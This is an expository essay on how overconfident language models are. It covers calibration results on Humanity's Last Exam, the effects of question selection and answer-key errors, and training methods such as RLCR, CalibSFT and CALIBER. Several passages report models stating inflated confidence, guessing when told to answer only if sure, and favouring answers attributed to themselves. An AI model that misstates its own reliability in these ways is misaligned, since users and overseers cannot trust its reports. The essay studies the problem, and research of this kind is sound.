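The same caution applies to the runner-up of November 2026, which had an accuracy of 46.5%. A model with that accuracy would match the runner-up's calibration error of about 20 by giving random confidences between 15% and 85%, and would get an error of about 4 by always giving 50%. The runner-up may be good at recognizing its own mistakes, but readers can't tell from the leaderboard.

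Lowering a model's confidence on every question would make it underconfident on easy ones. If o1 had also subtracted 40 points on GSM8K, it would have stated 60% confidence while being right 96% of the time. o3 had a mild form of this problem on GSM8K, where it was underconfident by 13 points and had a calibration error of 24. The other three models had calibration errors of 3 or 4.

o3's confidence did respond to difficulty to some extent. It was 29 points lower on HLE than on GSM8K, while accuracy was 76 points lower. For o1 the difference in confidence was only 7 points, with a difference of 88 in accuracy. So o3 had some sense that one set was harder than the other, much as the better models on LifeEval adjusted to the radius, but this did not help it tell right answers from wrong ones within HLE.

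The wording of the prompt also affects calibration. When Han and colleagues asked the models to explain their confidence scores, o3's mean confidence on GSM8K rose from 84% to 90% and its calibration error fell from 24 to 9, even though o3 never gave the explanations. HLE uses a single fixed prompt, so some of the differences between models on the leaderboard may come from how they react to that prompt.

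### Questions chosen because models failed them

The way the organizers chose the questions also makes the early models look overconfident. For example, a model that gives a confidence of 0.9 on each of 1,000 candidate questions and gets 900 right is perfectly calibrated. If the organizers then build an exam from only the 100 questions it got wrong, its accuracy on the exam is zero and its confidence is still 0.9, so it is overconfident by 90 percentage points.

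How much of the overconfidence at launch could this explain? Take a model that is perfectly calibrated on all the candidate questions. Let $p$ be its confidence in an answer and $A$ its accuracy over all the candidates, so that $\mathbb{E}[p] = A$. Its mean confidence on the questions it gets wrong is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathbb{E}[1-p]} = \frac{A - \mathbb{E}[p^2]}{1 - A} \le \frac{A - A^2}{1 - A} = A.$$

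A calibrated model's mean confidence on the questions it fails can be no higher than its overall accuracy. About 13,000 of the 70,000 attempts produced questions that the models failed, so any model used in the filtering could have answered at most about 81% of the candidates correctly. If it was perfectly calibrated on the candidates, its mean confidence on the ones it failed would be at most about 81%. It would probably be much lower, because a short-answer question was removed if even one model solved it.

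o1's mean confidence on HLE was 93%, which is too high for selection to be the whole explanation. The bound is rough, since some of the 70,000 attempts may have been new versions of the same question, and experts later cut the 13,000 questions down to a much smaller set. But it suggests that the models of early 2025 were truly overconfident on questions of this kind, though by less than their errors of 80 to 90 imply.

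Selection also explains why the models used to filter the questions didn't score exactly zero. Their answers vary between attempts, so they sometimes guess right on a second try. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI therefore warn that small score changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

The effect is weaker for later models, which were not used in the filtering. Some questions passed the filter because the older models were unlucky or had knowledge gaps specific to them. A new model is less likely to fail those questions, though it may still share many of the older models' weaknesses. Part of the fall in calibration error since launch could therefore have happened even if newer models were no better at judging their own answers.

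Later models may also have seen the questions in training, because the main set is public. That would raise their accuracy and lower their calibration error even if they handled unfamiliar questions no better. The organizers keep a private set to check for this, but Scale publishes no results for that set.

### Errors in the answer key

Filtering also raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys. Suppose that contributors submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have a wrong key, and that the models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter removes those 760 questions but keeps all 50 with wrong keys, because a model that answers one of them correctly is marked wrong. The share of wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%.

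HLE's questions were so specialized that the organizers didn't expect reviewers to check each solution in full, so such errors could get through review. The organizers later audited 200 questions and estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key on 15.4% of the public set. The figure was about 18% for a group of biology, chemistry and health questions, or 25% if a single dissenting expert was enough to count. FutureHouse, a research organization, had estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong.

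The most thorough check so far is *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), in which researchers at Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 questions with the help of outside experts and several models. They accepted 668 questions unchanged and corrected 1,143, though some corrections affected only the written solution, which isn't used in marking. They could not determine whether the other 689 were valid.

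They then tested models on the text questions with the old and the new versions.

| Model | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, corrected | Calibration error, original | Calibration error, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 56 | 49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 40 | 32 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 45 | 36 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 56 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 19.9% | 29.0% | 73 | 63 |

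Over the whole set, the models' accuracy rose by 8 to 12 points while their mean confidence hardly changed, so their calibration errors fell by 7 to 10 points. Accuracy and calibration error changed much more on questions where Zhai and colleagues had corrected the problem or the answer. On these, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14% to 52%, and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28.

These corrections may favor the models. The researchers treated disagreement between models and the answer key as a reason to recheck a question, and models also proposed some of the repairs. Experts made the final decisions, but a plausible answer from several models could have swayed them. If the new key leans toward answers that models tend to give, it will make the models look more accurate and less overconfident than they are. But some of the 689 unsettled questions probably have wrong keys too, which would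 make the models look worse than they are.

Even with the corrected key, the errors in the table range from 32 to 63. Wrong answers in the key account for some of the measured overconfidence on HLE, but probably not most of it.

HLE's organizers wanted every question to have a clear answer that was easy to verify, but some questions turned out to be near the limit of what experts can verify. For 689 of them, more than a quarter of the exam, a team of specialists couldn't establish whether the question and its answer were sound. Some of these only need an expert in the right field, since the team concentrated its repairs on mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. Others involve unstated assumptions or disagreements between experts.

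### Newer versions and newer models

The Center for AI Safety released a revised version, HLE-Rolling, on 17 September 2026, with a year of corrections from internal checks and outside experts. According to Scale Labs, the organizers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones they had held back. If "easy" means that current models answer them correctly, this change brings back the selection effect for those models, which may by itself raise their calibration errors. Results on HLE-Rolling and the original exam are therefore not directly comparable.

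HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, came out a few days later. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, now includes HLE-Diamond in the company's main index and lists the original HLE among its legacy tests.

The newest models have accuracy figures on HLE-Diamond but apparently no published calibration errors. In October 2026, Scale Labs reported only accuracy, ranking Gemini 4 Argon third with 53.2%. Since then, reported accuracy has reached 80% for Claude Fable 5.2, 72% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 71% for Gemini 4 Neon. Even the November leaderboard for the original exam lists Claude Sonnet 5.5's accuracy, 46.1%, without a calibration error.

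Refusals would complicate such a measurement. Claude Fable 5, an earlier model in the same line, refused 9% of HLE's questions and still scored 53%, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. HLE's marking rules count a refusal that gives neither an answer nor a confidence as a wrong answer with 100% confidence, so a model that declines to discuss certain topics would look overconfident about them.

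Calibration error will also become less informative as accuracy rises. A model that is right 80% of the time and gives 100% confidence in every answer has an error of only about 20, as low as the best on the November leaderboard. Most of HLE-Diamond is no longer hard for such a model, so we could learn little from a low calibration error there about the questions it still gets wrong. To study those, researchers would need to report confidence separately for the hardest questions, using other models' results to estimate difficulty.

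## Why does confidence fall more slowly than accuracy?

Part of the reason is statistical and applies to people as much as to language models. Someone who can only partly tell hard questions from easy ones will give confidences that vary less than their accuracy does, so they will be overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones.

Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994), in *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, developed this account to resolve a contradiction between studies of how people revise their opinions, which had found people underconfident, and studies of calibration, which had found them overconfident. The researchers reanalyzed three studies and got both results from the same data. People looked underconfident when the researchers measured the confidence they gave at each true probability, and overconfident when the researchers measured how often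 they were right at each level of confidence. In the researchers' model, random error alters a person's true judgment before the person states it as a number.

For example, suppose a person answers 300 questions with two possible answers each. She knows 100 of the answers, has a 75% chance of being right on another 100, and guesses on the rest. Her stated confidence is equally likely to be accurate, 25 points too high or 25 points too low, except that it can't go above 100% or below 50%. On the questions she knows, her mean confidence is 92%, so she is underconfident by 8 points. On the questions she guesses, it is 58%, so she is overconfident by 8 points. Of the 100 or so answers she gives with complete certainty, 92% are right. Over all 300 questions, her stated confidence is too high as often as it is too low, and its mean equals her accuracy.

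### A worked example

In a language model, the noise may lie in its sense of how hard a question is. Let $a$ be the model's chance of answering a particular question correctly, with an average of 0.7 over all the questions, and suppose that the model has only a noisy impression of $a$. Its best estimate then lies somewhere between that impression and the average. If the noise has the same variance as $a$ itself, the best linear estimate is exactly halfway, and the model's mean confidence on questions with a given $a$ is

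$$\text{confidence} = 0.7 + 0.5\,(a - 0.7).$$

| Accuracy | Confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.825 | −0.125 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| 0.10 | 0.40 | +0.30 |

Confidence falls half as fast as accuracy. The model can still be perfectly calibrated over the whole set, and it makes the best use of the information it has. It is overconfident on the hard questions only because it can't fully tell which ones are hard. *Cognitive uncertainty* reports a similar pattern in experiments on people, whose probability judgments moved toward an intermediate value when they were unsure.

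A constant bias, such as adding 0.10 to every confidence, would raise overconfidence by the same amount in every row and leave the difference between easy and hard questions unchanged. Overconfidence would grow faster with difficulty only if the factor of 0.5, which measures how strongly confidence responds to accuracy, were smaller.

The results on LifeEval, the test about life expectancy, fit the noise account. Michael and colleagues found that the correlation between stated confidence and the true chance of being right averaged 0.94 for reasoning models and 0.48 for chat models. The slopes they measured imply that the factor was about 0.83 for reasoning models and 0.27 for chat models.

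### How much of the effect is an artifact?

Juslin and colleagues object that psychologists often mistook such statistical effects for a flaw in human thinking. In 17 data sets from their own laboratory, overconfidence rose by 6.3 points for every 10 points that accuracy fell. They estimated that errors at the ends of the confidence scale alone would produce about 2.2 of those points. To remove the effect of luck, they split each data set in two and took accuracy from one half and overconfidence from the other. After both corrections, 2 of the 6.3 points remained, which was not statistically significant. They warn that the corrections rest on assumptions whose errors may add up.

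The choice of questions also affected overconfidence. Juslin and colleagues compared 95 results from questions that researchers had picked with 35 from questions about items drawn at random from a defined group, such as all large German cities. Mean confidence was 73% for both, but accuracy was 64% on the picked questions and 72% on the random ones, so overconfidence almost disappeared with random selection. Even among hard sets with the same accuracy, 65%, overconfidence was 10 points for picked questions and 5 for random ones. Researchers may tend to pick questions on which a usually reliable way of guessing fails, much as the filter for Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that models got wrong.

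Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, shows how little it takes to produce the effect. Let $d$ be the accuracy on a test and $f$ the mean confidence. Across many tests,

$$\mathrm{cov}(d,\, f - d) = \mathrm{cov}(d, f) - \mathrm{var}(d),$$

and a negative value means that overconfidence is higher on tests with lower accuracy. This happens whenever confidence varies less from test to test than accuracy does. A person who gives the exact chance of success on every question will still show the effect, because luck moves accuracy and leaves confidence alone. Someone who answers at random and pays no attention to the questions will show it as well. Merkle concludes that the effect can't support one theory of confidence over another.

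LifeEval avoids the part of this objection about luck, because its difficulty and scores both come from life tables. Errors at the ends of the scale remain possible, but they are unlikely to explain the chat models' average slope of 0.732. That is more than three times the 0.22 that Juslin and colleagues attributed to such errors in people. These errors might explain all of the reasoning models' average slope of 0.168. The comparison is rough because people used a scale from 0.5 to 1 and the models used one from 0 to 1.

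Juslin and colleagues also accept that some of the effect can be real. If accuracy and confidence are imperfectly related even without measurement error, the same hard topics will produce overconfidence every time. They doubt that this shows a bias in reasoning. That doubt makes little difference to someone deciding whether to rely on an answer, because confidence on hard questions is too high either way.

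### Training that rewards the best answer

The noise account doesn't explain why models are usually too confident on average, or why some models' confidence tracks difficulty so much worse than others'. Training may explain some of this. Developers first train a language model to predict text (pretraining), which produces a *base model*. They then train it to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer (post-training). OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) showed that the base model's token probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but much less so after reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers.

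Suppose that the evidence in a question leaves a 60% chance that the answer is A and a 40% chance that it is B, and let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to A. Pretraining minimizes the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Here that average is

$$-0.6 \log q - 0.4 \log(1-q),$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.6$. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give a more general argument. If a model's high probabilities were too high overall, simply scaling them down would reduce the loss, so pretraining tends to remove such errors.

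Now suppose that reinforcement learning gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. The expected reward is

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q,$$

which is highest at $q = 1$. The model learns to answer A every time, with a token probability near 1, although A is right only 60% of the time. If training went this far on every question, overconfidence would equal the error rate. It would be 5 points at 95% accuracy and 70 points at 30%, so this mechanism predicts that overconfidence grows with difficulty.

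Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this by comparing three versions of Mistral 7B. The base model and a version trained to imitate example answers, with the same kind of loss as pretraining, were better calibrated. A version also trained on preferences between pairs of answers was significantly miscalibrated. This suggests that preference training caused most of the miscalibration.

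*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) reports a larger comparison. It used MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, to test six models before and after post-training. It tested the post-trained models both with and without the chat template, the markers that divide a conversation into the user's and the assistant's turns. The table gives accuracy with the template and expected calibration errors in percentage points. The last column gives the error of a model that is certain of every answer.

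| Model | Accuracy | Base model | Post-trained, no template | Post-trained, template | Error if always certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 30B | 83% | 4 | 11 | 14 | 17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 79% | 6 | 8 | 11 | 21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74% | 10 | 22 | 25 | 26 |
| Qwen3 4B | 73% | 4 | 24 | 24 | 27 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 7 | 12 | 17 | 31 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58% | 6 | 38 | 42 | 42 |

Post-training raised the average error from 6 points to 19, and the template raised it to 22. The Qwen and Gemma models came within about 3 points of the error that complete certainty would have given them, while the Llama models had about half that error. After post-training, the least accurate model had the largest error, as the mechanism predicts, but the base models showed no clear relation between accuracy and error. The models also differ in more than accuracy, and the researchers didn't separate easy questions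 from hard ones.

These results concern token probabilities, but Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that post-training worsens the calibration of stated confidence too. When they asked models for a percentage confidence in each of the four options in turn, the average calibration error was 39 points for the base models and 61 for the post-trained ones with the template. These errors aren't comparable with those in the table, because three of the four options were always wrong. Stated confidence had seemed to avoid the problem because, in 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues found that post-trained models were better calibrated when they stated a confidence than when researchers used their token probabilities.

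A possible reason is that reinforcement learning trains models to sound confident. Jixuan Leng and colleagues found in 2025 that the systems that score answers during this training often give higher scores to confident responses, whether or not they are correct. This pressure doesn't depend on a question's difficulty, so it should raise confidence by roughly the same amount on all but easy questions, where confidence is already near 100%.

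### Scoring that rewards guessing

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or for "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points on average, while admitting ignorance scores none. Kalai and colleagues show that admitting ignorance is never the best choice under such scoring. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine score answers only as right or wrong, while the tenth, WildBench, may give partial credit for admitting ignorance. Developers who train and select models to do well on these tests therefore favor models that guess.

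A model that always answers and one that admits ignorance behave almost alike on easy questions, but on hard questions the first gives many wrong answers where the second would say it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

But a model can guess without being overconfident. If it states 10% confidence in its guesses and one in ten is right, it is well calibrated. When scoring counts only right answers, the score doesn't depend on the stated confidence. Such scoring explains why models answer questions they should leave alone, and why developers have had little reason to improve calibration, but it doesn't explain why a model would say 90%. Kalai and colleagues support their case with a mathematical argument and a survey of benchmarks, but they did not train models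 under different scoring rules and compare their confidence.

Their remedy would make confidence matter. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some threshold $t$, and a wrong answer would cost $t/(1-t)$ points. For a model with a chance $p$ of being right, the expected score of an answer is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t},$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. With a threshold of 0.9, a wrong answer costs 9 points, so a model that overestimates its chances would lose heavily on hard questions.

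### Longer reasoning

When a reasoning model writes more before answering, it may uncover a mistake, but it may also produce more arguments for a wrong answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at three levels of reasoning and averaged the results. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from the lowest level to the highest raised accuracy by 10.8 points and reduced expected calibration error by 5.5. On SimpleQA, which has short factual questions, accuracy rose only slightly and calibration error rose by much more.

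The difference makes sense because reasoning can solve a physics problem but can't supply a date that the model never learned. Mei and colleagues also looked at questions that a model got wrong at all three levels. Its accuracy on these is zero, so its expected calibration error equals its mean confidence. Between the lowest and highest levels, mean confidence in these wrong answers rose by about 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

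This predicts that longer reasoning should improve calibration on hard questions while it still raises accuracy, and worsen it once accuracy stops rising, so the bias should neither stay constant nor grow steadily with difficulty. That may be why reasoning models did well on LifeEval, where they could work out how the radius affects the odds, yet became more overconfident on facts they didn't know. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may keep gaining accuracy from much longer reasoning.

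Some of the added confidence seems to come from models not questioning their own reasoning. Mei and colleagues gave the written reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to look for flaws. This reduced calibration error for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident. A neutral request to assess the reasoning slightly raised the average error.

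### Confidence in its own answers

A model may also be more confident in an answer because the conversation presents it as the model's own. To test this, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues placed the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if the model had given it, or in the user's turn. They then measured the model's confidence in three ways: the token probability of "true" when the model judged the answer, a percentage the model stated, and a phrase it chose from "very low" to "very high".

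On MMLU, the six models were more confident in answers from the assistant's turn than in answers from the user's turn. The average difference was 16 points when confidence was measured by token probabilities, 18 by percentages and 27 by phrases. Expected calibration error rose by 10, 18 and 26 points on the same three measures, and GPT-5.2's confidence rose by 8, 11 and 22 points. Sycophancy, the tendency of models to agree with users, would instead have raised confidence in the user's answers.

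The researchers tested all four options for each question, so the model hadn't chosen most of the answers in its turn. This makes the result stronger, because an answer that a model picks after working on a question has some evidence behind it, while an answer that researchers inserted has no such evidence. The models' confidences in the four options should add up to 100%, but their sum averaged between 198% and 315% when the options appeared in the assistant's turn. In the user's turn the sum was still between 135% and 243%, so ownership explains only part of the overconfidence.

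It isn't clear whether this bias grows with difficulty. With confidence given as a percentage, the average increase was 10 points on GSM8K's simple mathematics problems, 18 on MMLU and 8 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. These sets differ in too many ways to show a trend. But the largest increases were for wrong answers that models had rightly given almost no confidence when they appeared in the user's turn. If ownership added 30 points to confidence in wrong answers and none to confidence in right ones, mean confidence would rise by 1.5 points on a set with 5% wrong answers and by 21 points on one with 70%. A bias that depends only on whether an answer is wrong can therefore look like one that depends on difficulty.

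Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest moving a model's answer to the user's turn before asking for its confidence. Doing so lowers calibration error, but their plots show no clear difference between its effects on right and wrong answers. As with o3 on Humanity's Last Exam, much of the improvement may come simply from lower confidence.

### What this means for still harder questions

Suppose a model with the confidence rule in the worked example answers questions on which its accuracy is only 10%. If it estimates their difficulty as well as before, it will state 40% confidence and be overconfident by 30 points. If it can't detect their difficulty at all, it will state its usual 70% and be overconfident by 60 points. If post-training has pushed its token probabilities to 1, confidence based on them will be 90 points too high. The model's record on easier questions can show how well it distinguishes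 difficulty among those questions, but its estimates may be noisier on unfamiliar ones.

Base models may not be a safe alternative. Nakkiran and colleagues predict that they will be well calibrated when they answer without written reasoning. Specifically, the prediction applies when a model can easily learn to predict, from the question alone, how its answers will be distributed. That seems much less likely for a problem that takes pages of work.

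The effect of longer reasoning is especially hard to predict. Without an answer key, researchers can't tell when accuracy has stopped rising and extra confidence is no longer justified. They see only the confidence, which may rise whether or not accuracy does. Incentives to guess add to the problem, because a model that has learned to answer when it has a 10% chance of being right may well do the same at 1%.

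Ownership bias is easier to study on questions too hard to verify, because measuring it doesn't require an answer key. Researchers can put the same proposed answer to an unsolved problem in either the assistant's turn or the user's turn, then compare the model's confidence in each case. If the two confidences differ, at least one is wrong, and both may be, since confidence also tends to be too high when the answer is in the user's turn.

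## Does calibration learned on familiar questions carry over to harder ones?

Further training can undo some of the overconfidence that post-training causes. A developer has the model answer many questions, compares its confidence with how often it is right, and adjusts the model to reduce the gap. This requires labels, so people must be able to mark the answers to the training questions. The training helps on harder questions only if its effect carries over to them.

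New questions can differ from the training questions in topic, difficulty or both. Suppose a model learns calibration on algebra problems and solves 80% of them. Testing it on medical questions that it also gets right 80% of the time changes only the topic, while testing it on algebra problems that it solves 20% of the time changes only the difficulty. Difficulty matters more to someone who wants to use a model's calibration on easy questions to judge its calibration on hard ones, but most experiments change the topic, and many change both.

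In 2019 Yaniv Ovadia and colleagues tested classifiers of images, text and online advertisements on data that differed more and more from the training data. Classifiers that were well calibrated on familiar data often became poorly calibrated as the data changed, though averaging several separately trained networks helped. In 2022 Saurav Kadavath and colleagues trained language models to predict whether they knew an answer. The predictions partly carried over to new tasks but were poorly calibrated there. In the same year Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans taught GPT-3 to state its confidence on addition and subtraction problems, then tested it on other arithmetic, where it stayed moderately calibrated. One of the two new problem sets was easier for GPT-3 than the training problems, so that set tested only whether its confidence would rise with its accuracy, not whether it would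 fall on harder problems.

### A reward for accurate confidence

Ordinary reinforcement learning gives a point for a right answer and ignores the confidence. In 2025 Mehul Damani and colleagues proposed *reinforcement learning with calibration rewards* (RLCR), which subtracts the answer's Brier score as a penalty for inaccurate confidence:

$$R = y - (p - y)^2.$$

If the model's true chance of being right is $a$, the expected reward works out to

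$$\mathbb{E}[R] = a^2 - (p - a)^2.$$

The average reward is highest when the model's stated confidence $p$ equals its chance of being right, $a$. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.36 on average if it states a confidence of 0.60, and 0.24 if it states 0.95. The reward also grows with $a$, so the model still benefits from getting more answers right. If the reward consisted only of the confidence penalty, the model could get a perfect score by giving obviously wrong answers with zero confidence.

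Damani and colleagues reported better calibration on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks, with no loss of accuracy. Two other groups have since used the method on different models. Wang and colleagues used it to train the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems, then tested the model on eight problem sets in mathematics and eight in other subjects. Its average expected calibration error fell from 34 points to 14 in mathematics and from 47 to 31 in the other subjects.

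These averages mix topic with difficulty, because the model was right 65% of the time on the mathematics sets and 44% on the others. Sorting the sets by accuracy partly separates topic from difficulty. The table leaves out three mathematics sets.

| Test set | Subject | Accuracy | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | mathematics | 95% | 6 |
| MATH-500 | mathematics | 91% | 8 |
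| DROP | reading | 81% | 5 |
| HotpotQA | general knowledge | 66% | 20 |
| OlympiadBench | mathematics | 63% | 8 |
| TriviaQA | general knowledge | 55% | 23 |
| MinervaMath | mathematics | 52% | 23 |
| AIME 2026 | mathematics | 48% | 23 |
| MuSiQue | general knowledge | 48% | 15 |
| LiveBench | reasoning puzzles | 32% | 29 |
| WebQuestions | general knowledge | 25% | 56 |
| NQOpen | general knowledge | 23% | 52 |
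| PopQA | general knowledge | 21% | 48 |

On question sets where the model was right about half the time, its calibration error was no larger on the unfamiliar subjects than on mathematics. At about 65% accuracy, the error was larger on HotpotQA than on OlympiadBench, so the change of topic made calibration somewhat worse there. The largest errors were all on sets where the model was right at most a quarter of the time. None of the mathematics sets was that hard for it, so we can't tell how much of those errors comes from difficulty and how much from the unfamiliar topic.

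Even within the familiar subject, training didn't make confidence follow difficulty. From MATH-500 to MinervaMath, accuracy fell by 39.1 points while mean confidence fell by only 9.7, about a quarter as much. That ratio is about as poor as the chat models' on LifeEval. MinervaMath differs from MATH-500 in more than difficulty, since its problems come from university courses that include physics and chemistry. But the error was just as large on AIME 2026, a mathematics competition for high-school students.

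### Why the reward has little effect on rare values

Part of the problem is that a model learns only from the confidence levels it actually gives. Before any calibration training, Qwen3-8B and two other small models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, and they mostly gave high confidence even when they were wrong. Wang and colleagues call this starting distribution the *confidence prior*.

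They then worked out what such a prior does to training. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that the model gives the confidence value $c_i$, let $u_i$ be the average calibration reward for that value, and let $J$ be the average over all the values the model gives. Training changes the model's preference $\eta_i$ for the value in proportion to

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

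Because of the factor $\pi_i$, training barely increases the frequency of a value the model rarely gives, however good that value is. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of being right and gives confidence 0.95 in 99% of its responses and 0.40 in the other 1%. The average penalty is 0.54 at confidence 0.95 and 0.24 at confidence 0.40, so 0.40 is far better, but the push toward it is only 0.01 × 0.30, or 0.003. If the model gave the two values equally often, the push would be about 0.076, or 25 times as strong. In this experiment the model answered each training question eight times per step, so a value with a 1% chance had only about an 8% chance of coming up in a given step.

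After RLCR, the three most common confidence values still made up about two thirds of all confidences on a typical test set. Calibration error fell during training, but AUROC fell too, which suggests that the model lowered its usual values without learning which answers were more likely to be wrong. On the mathematics test sets, however, AUROC rose from 0.72 before training to 0.82 after. These results may be compatible, because training left out questions the model always or never solved, while the test sets include them, which makes a high AUROC easier to reach.

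### Teaching a wider range of confidences first

The remedy that Wang and colleagues propose, *CalibSFT*, adds a stage before reinforcement learning in which the model imitates examples with better confidences.

1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and a program marks the answers. The share of right answers is the success rate $q$.
2. Each response gets a new confidence, $0.5q + 0.5y$, halfway between the success rate and its own outcome. If the model solved a question in 30 of 50 attempts, the right answers get 0.80 and the wrong ones 0.30. The average is still 0.60.
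3. The researchers pick the same number of responses for each confidence value. Without this step, 61% of the values would be exactly 0 or 1.
4. The model learns to reproduce the confidence in all of these responses, but the reasoning and answers only in the right ones.

Reinforcement learning then proceeds as before. With CalibSFT, RLCR's average expected calibration error fell from 14 points to 9 on mathematics and from 31 to 18 on the other subjects. It fell from 23 to 12 on both MinervaMath and AIME 2026. The extra stage also reduced the average error for each of four other forms of calibration training.

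Calibration errors remained large on the hardest general-knowledge questions. On NQOpen, the error fell from 52.4 points to 30.9. The model still answered only 24% of these questions correctly, while its mean confidence fell from about 76% to at most 55%. The errors on WebQuestions and PopQA were still 36 and 32 points.

Some of the improvement on these sets may come from generally lower confidence. The balanced examples have an average confidence of about 0.5, far below what an accurate model should give on easy questions. After CalibSFT alone, calibration error on GSM8K rose from 3 points to 31. Since the model was right 95% of the time there, almost all of that error must be underconfidence. Reinforcement learning on mathematics then corrected the underconfidence on GSM8K, but there was less opportunity to correct it on other subjects. On DROP, the easiest of those, adding CalibSFT to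 RLCR raised the error from about 5 points to 11. AUROC on NQOpen rose only from 0.70 to 0.72, so the model was hardly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

The model's confidence did become a better guide to which question sets it would answer more accurately. Across the eight unfamiliar sets, the correlation between mean confidence and accuracy rose from 0.51 to 0.73, which lowering confidence uniformly couldn't produce. On mathematics, the correlation rose from 0.77 to 0.96.

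Wang and colleagues also tested whether the confidences were good enough to act on by looking for a confidence threshold above which they could guarantee, with 95% certainty, that at most 20% of answers were wrong. On the unfamiliar sets, they found no such threshold for the model trained with RLCR alone. They found one with CalibSFT, but only 20% of the answers were above it, compared with 54.5% for a perfect ranking. To find the threshold, they used labels for half of the questions in those same sets.

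### Confidence before and after reasoning

Finlay and colleagues' method, CALIBER, trains the model to give one confidence before it reasons, which should match its success rate, and another after it answers, which should match the outcome. The training questions are mathematics problems with numerical answers. When the researchers trained everything at once, the first confidence soon settled on a handful of values, so they trained that confidence alone for the first 100 to 400 steps.

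The table gives expected calibration errors, in points, for the 30-billion-parameter model. The accuracies are for the model trained with CALIBER, and that model's calibration errors are for its confidence after answering.

| Test set | Accuracy | Before training | Reward for right answers only | RLCR | CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics like the training set | 82% | 13.7 | 16.2 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
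| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 58% | 24.8 | 40.0 | 13.0 | 2.5 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 57% | 29.8 | 41.8 | 14.4 | 11.1 |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 5% | 88.7 | 94.2 | 43.7 | 39.9 |

GPQA and TriviaQA were equally hard for the model, and both were unfamiliar. After CALIBER training, the model's calibration error was as small on GPQA as on the mathematics problems, but it was 11 points on TriviaQA, perhaps because science questions require the kind of reasoning the model was trained on.

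TriviaQA and SimpleQA both consist of short factual questions, so they differ mainly in difficulty. As accuracy fell from 57% on TriviaQA to 5% on SimpleQA, calibration error rose from 11 percentage points to 40. At 5% accuracy, nearly all of that error must be overconfidence. The model had been trained on mathematics, which provided little feedback on how rarely it answered such factual questions correctly.

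In a further experiment, Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets, so that confidence before reasoning had to predict the single outcome and confidence after answering had to predict the success rate. In their 7-billion-parameter model, this made almost no difference on mathematics, where the calibration error was 2.4 points with the swapped targets and 2.8 with the original ones. On SimpleQA, the error was 53 points with the swapped targets and 30 with the original ones. Choosing between the two versions by their calibration on mathematics would therefore have favored the one that was far worse on hard factual questions.

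The researchers used the mathematics test questions to decide which stage of training to report for each method. This makes the mathematics results look slightly better than they should, which may explain some of the apparent loss on unfamiliar questions.

### Moving a correction from easy questions to hard ones

A developer can also correct a model's confidences without changing the model. A *calibration map* is a rule, learned from labeled answers, that turns a raw confidence into a corrected one. If answers with a raw confidence of 0.95 are right 80% of the time, the map turns 0.95 into 0.80. A common way to learn this map is *isotonic regression*, which finds the best-fitting rule under which a higher raw confidence never gets a lower corrected one.

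Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, learned calibration maps on one set of questions and applied them to another. They used GSM8K and GSMHard, which has the same kind of problems with much larger numbers, so the two sets differ almost only in difficulty. Llama 3.1 8B answered 82% of GSM8K questions and 35% of GSMHard questions correctly, while Qwen3 4B answered 94% and 70% correctly. Each model's confidence was the average token probability of its final answer. The table gives expected calibration errors in points.

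| Questions | Correction | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSMHard | none | 62 | 30 |
| GSMHard | map from GSM8K | 41 | 26 |
| GSMHard | map from GSMHard | 6 | 8 |
| GSM8K | none | 17 | 6 |
| GSM8K | map from GSMHard | 36 | 30 |
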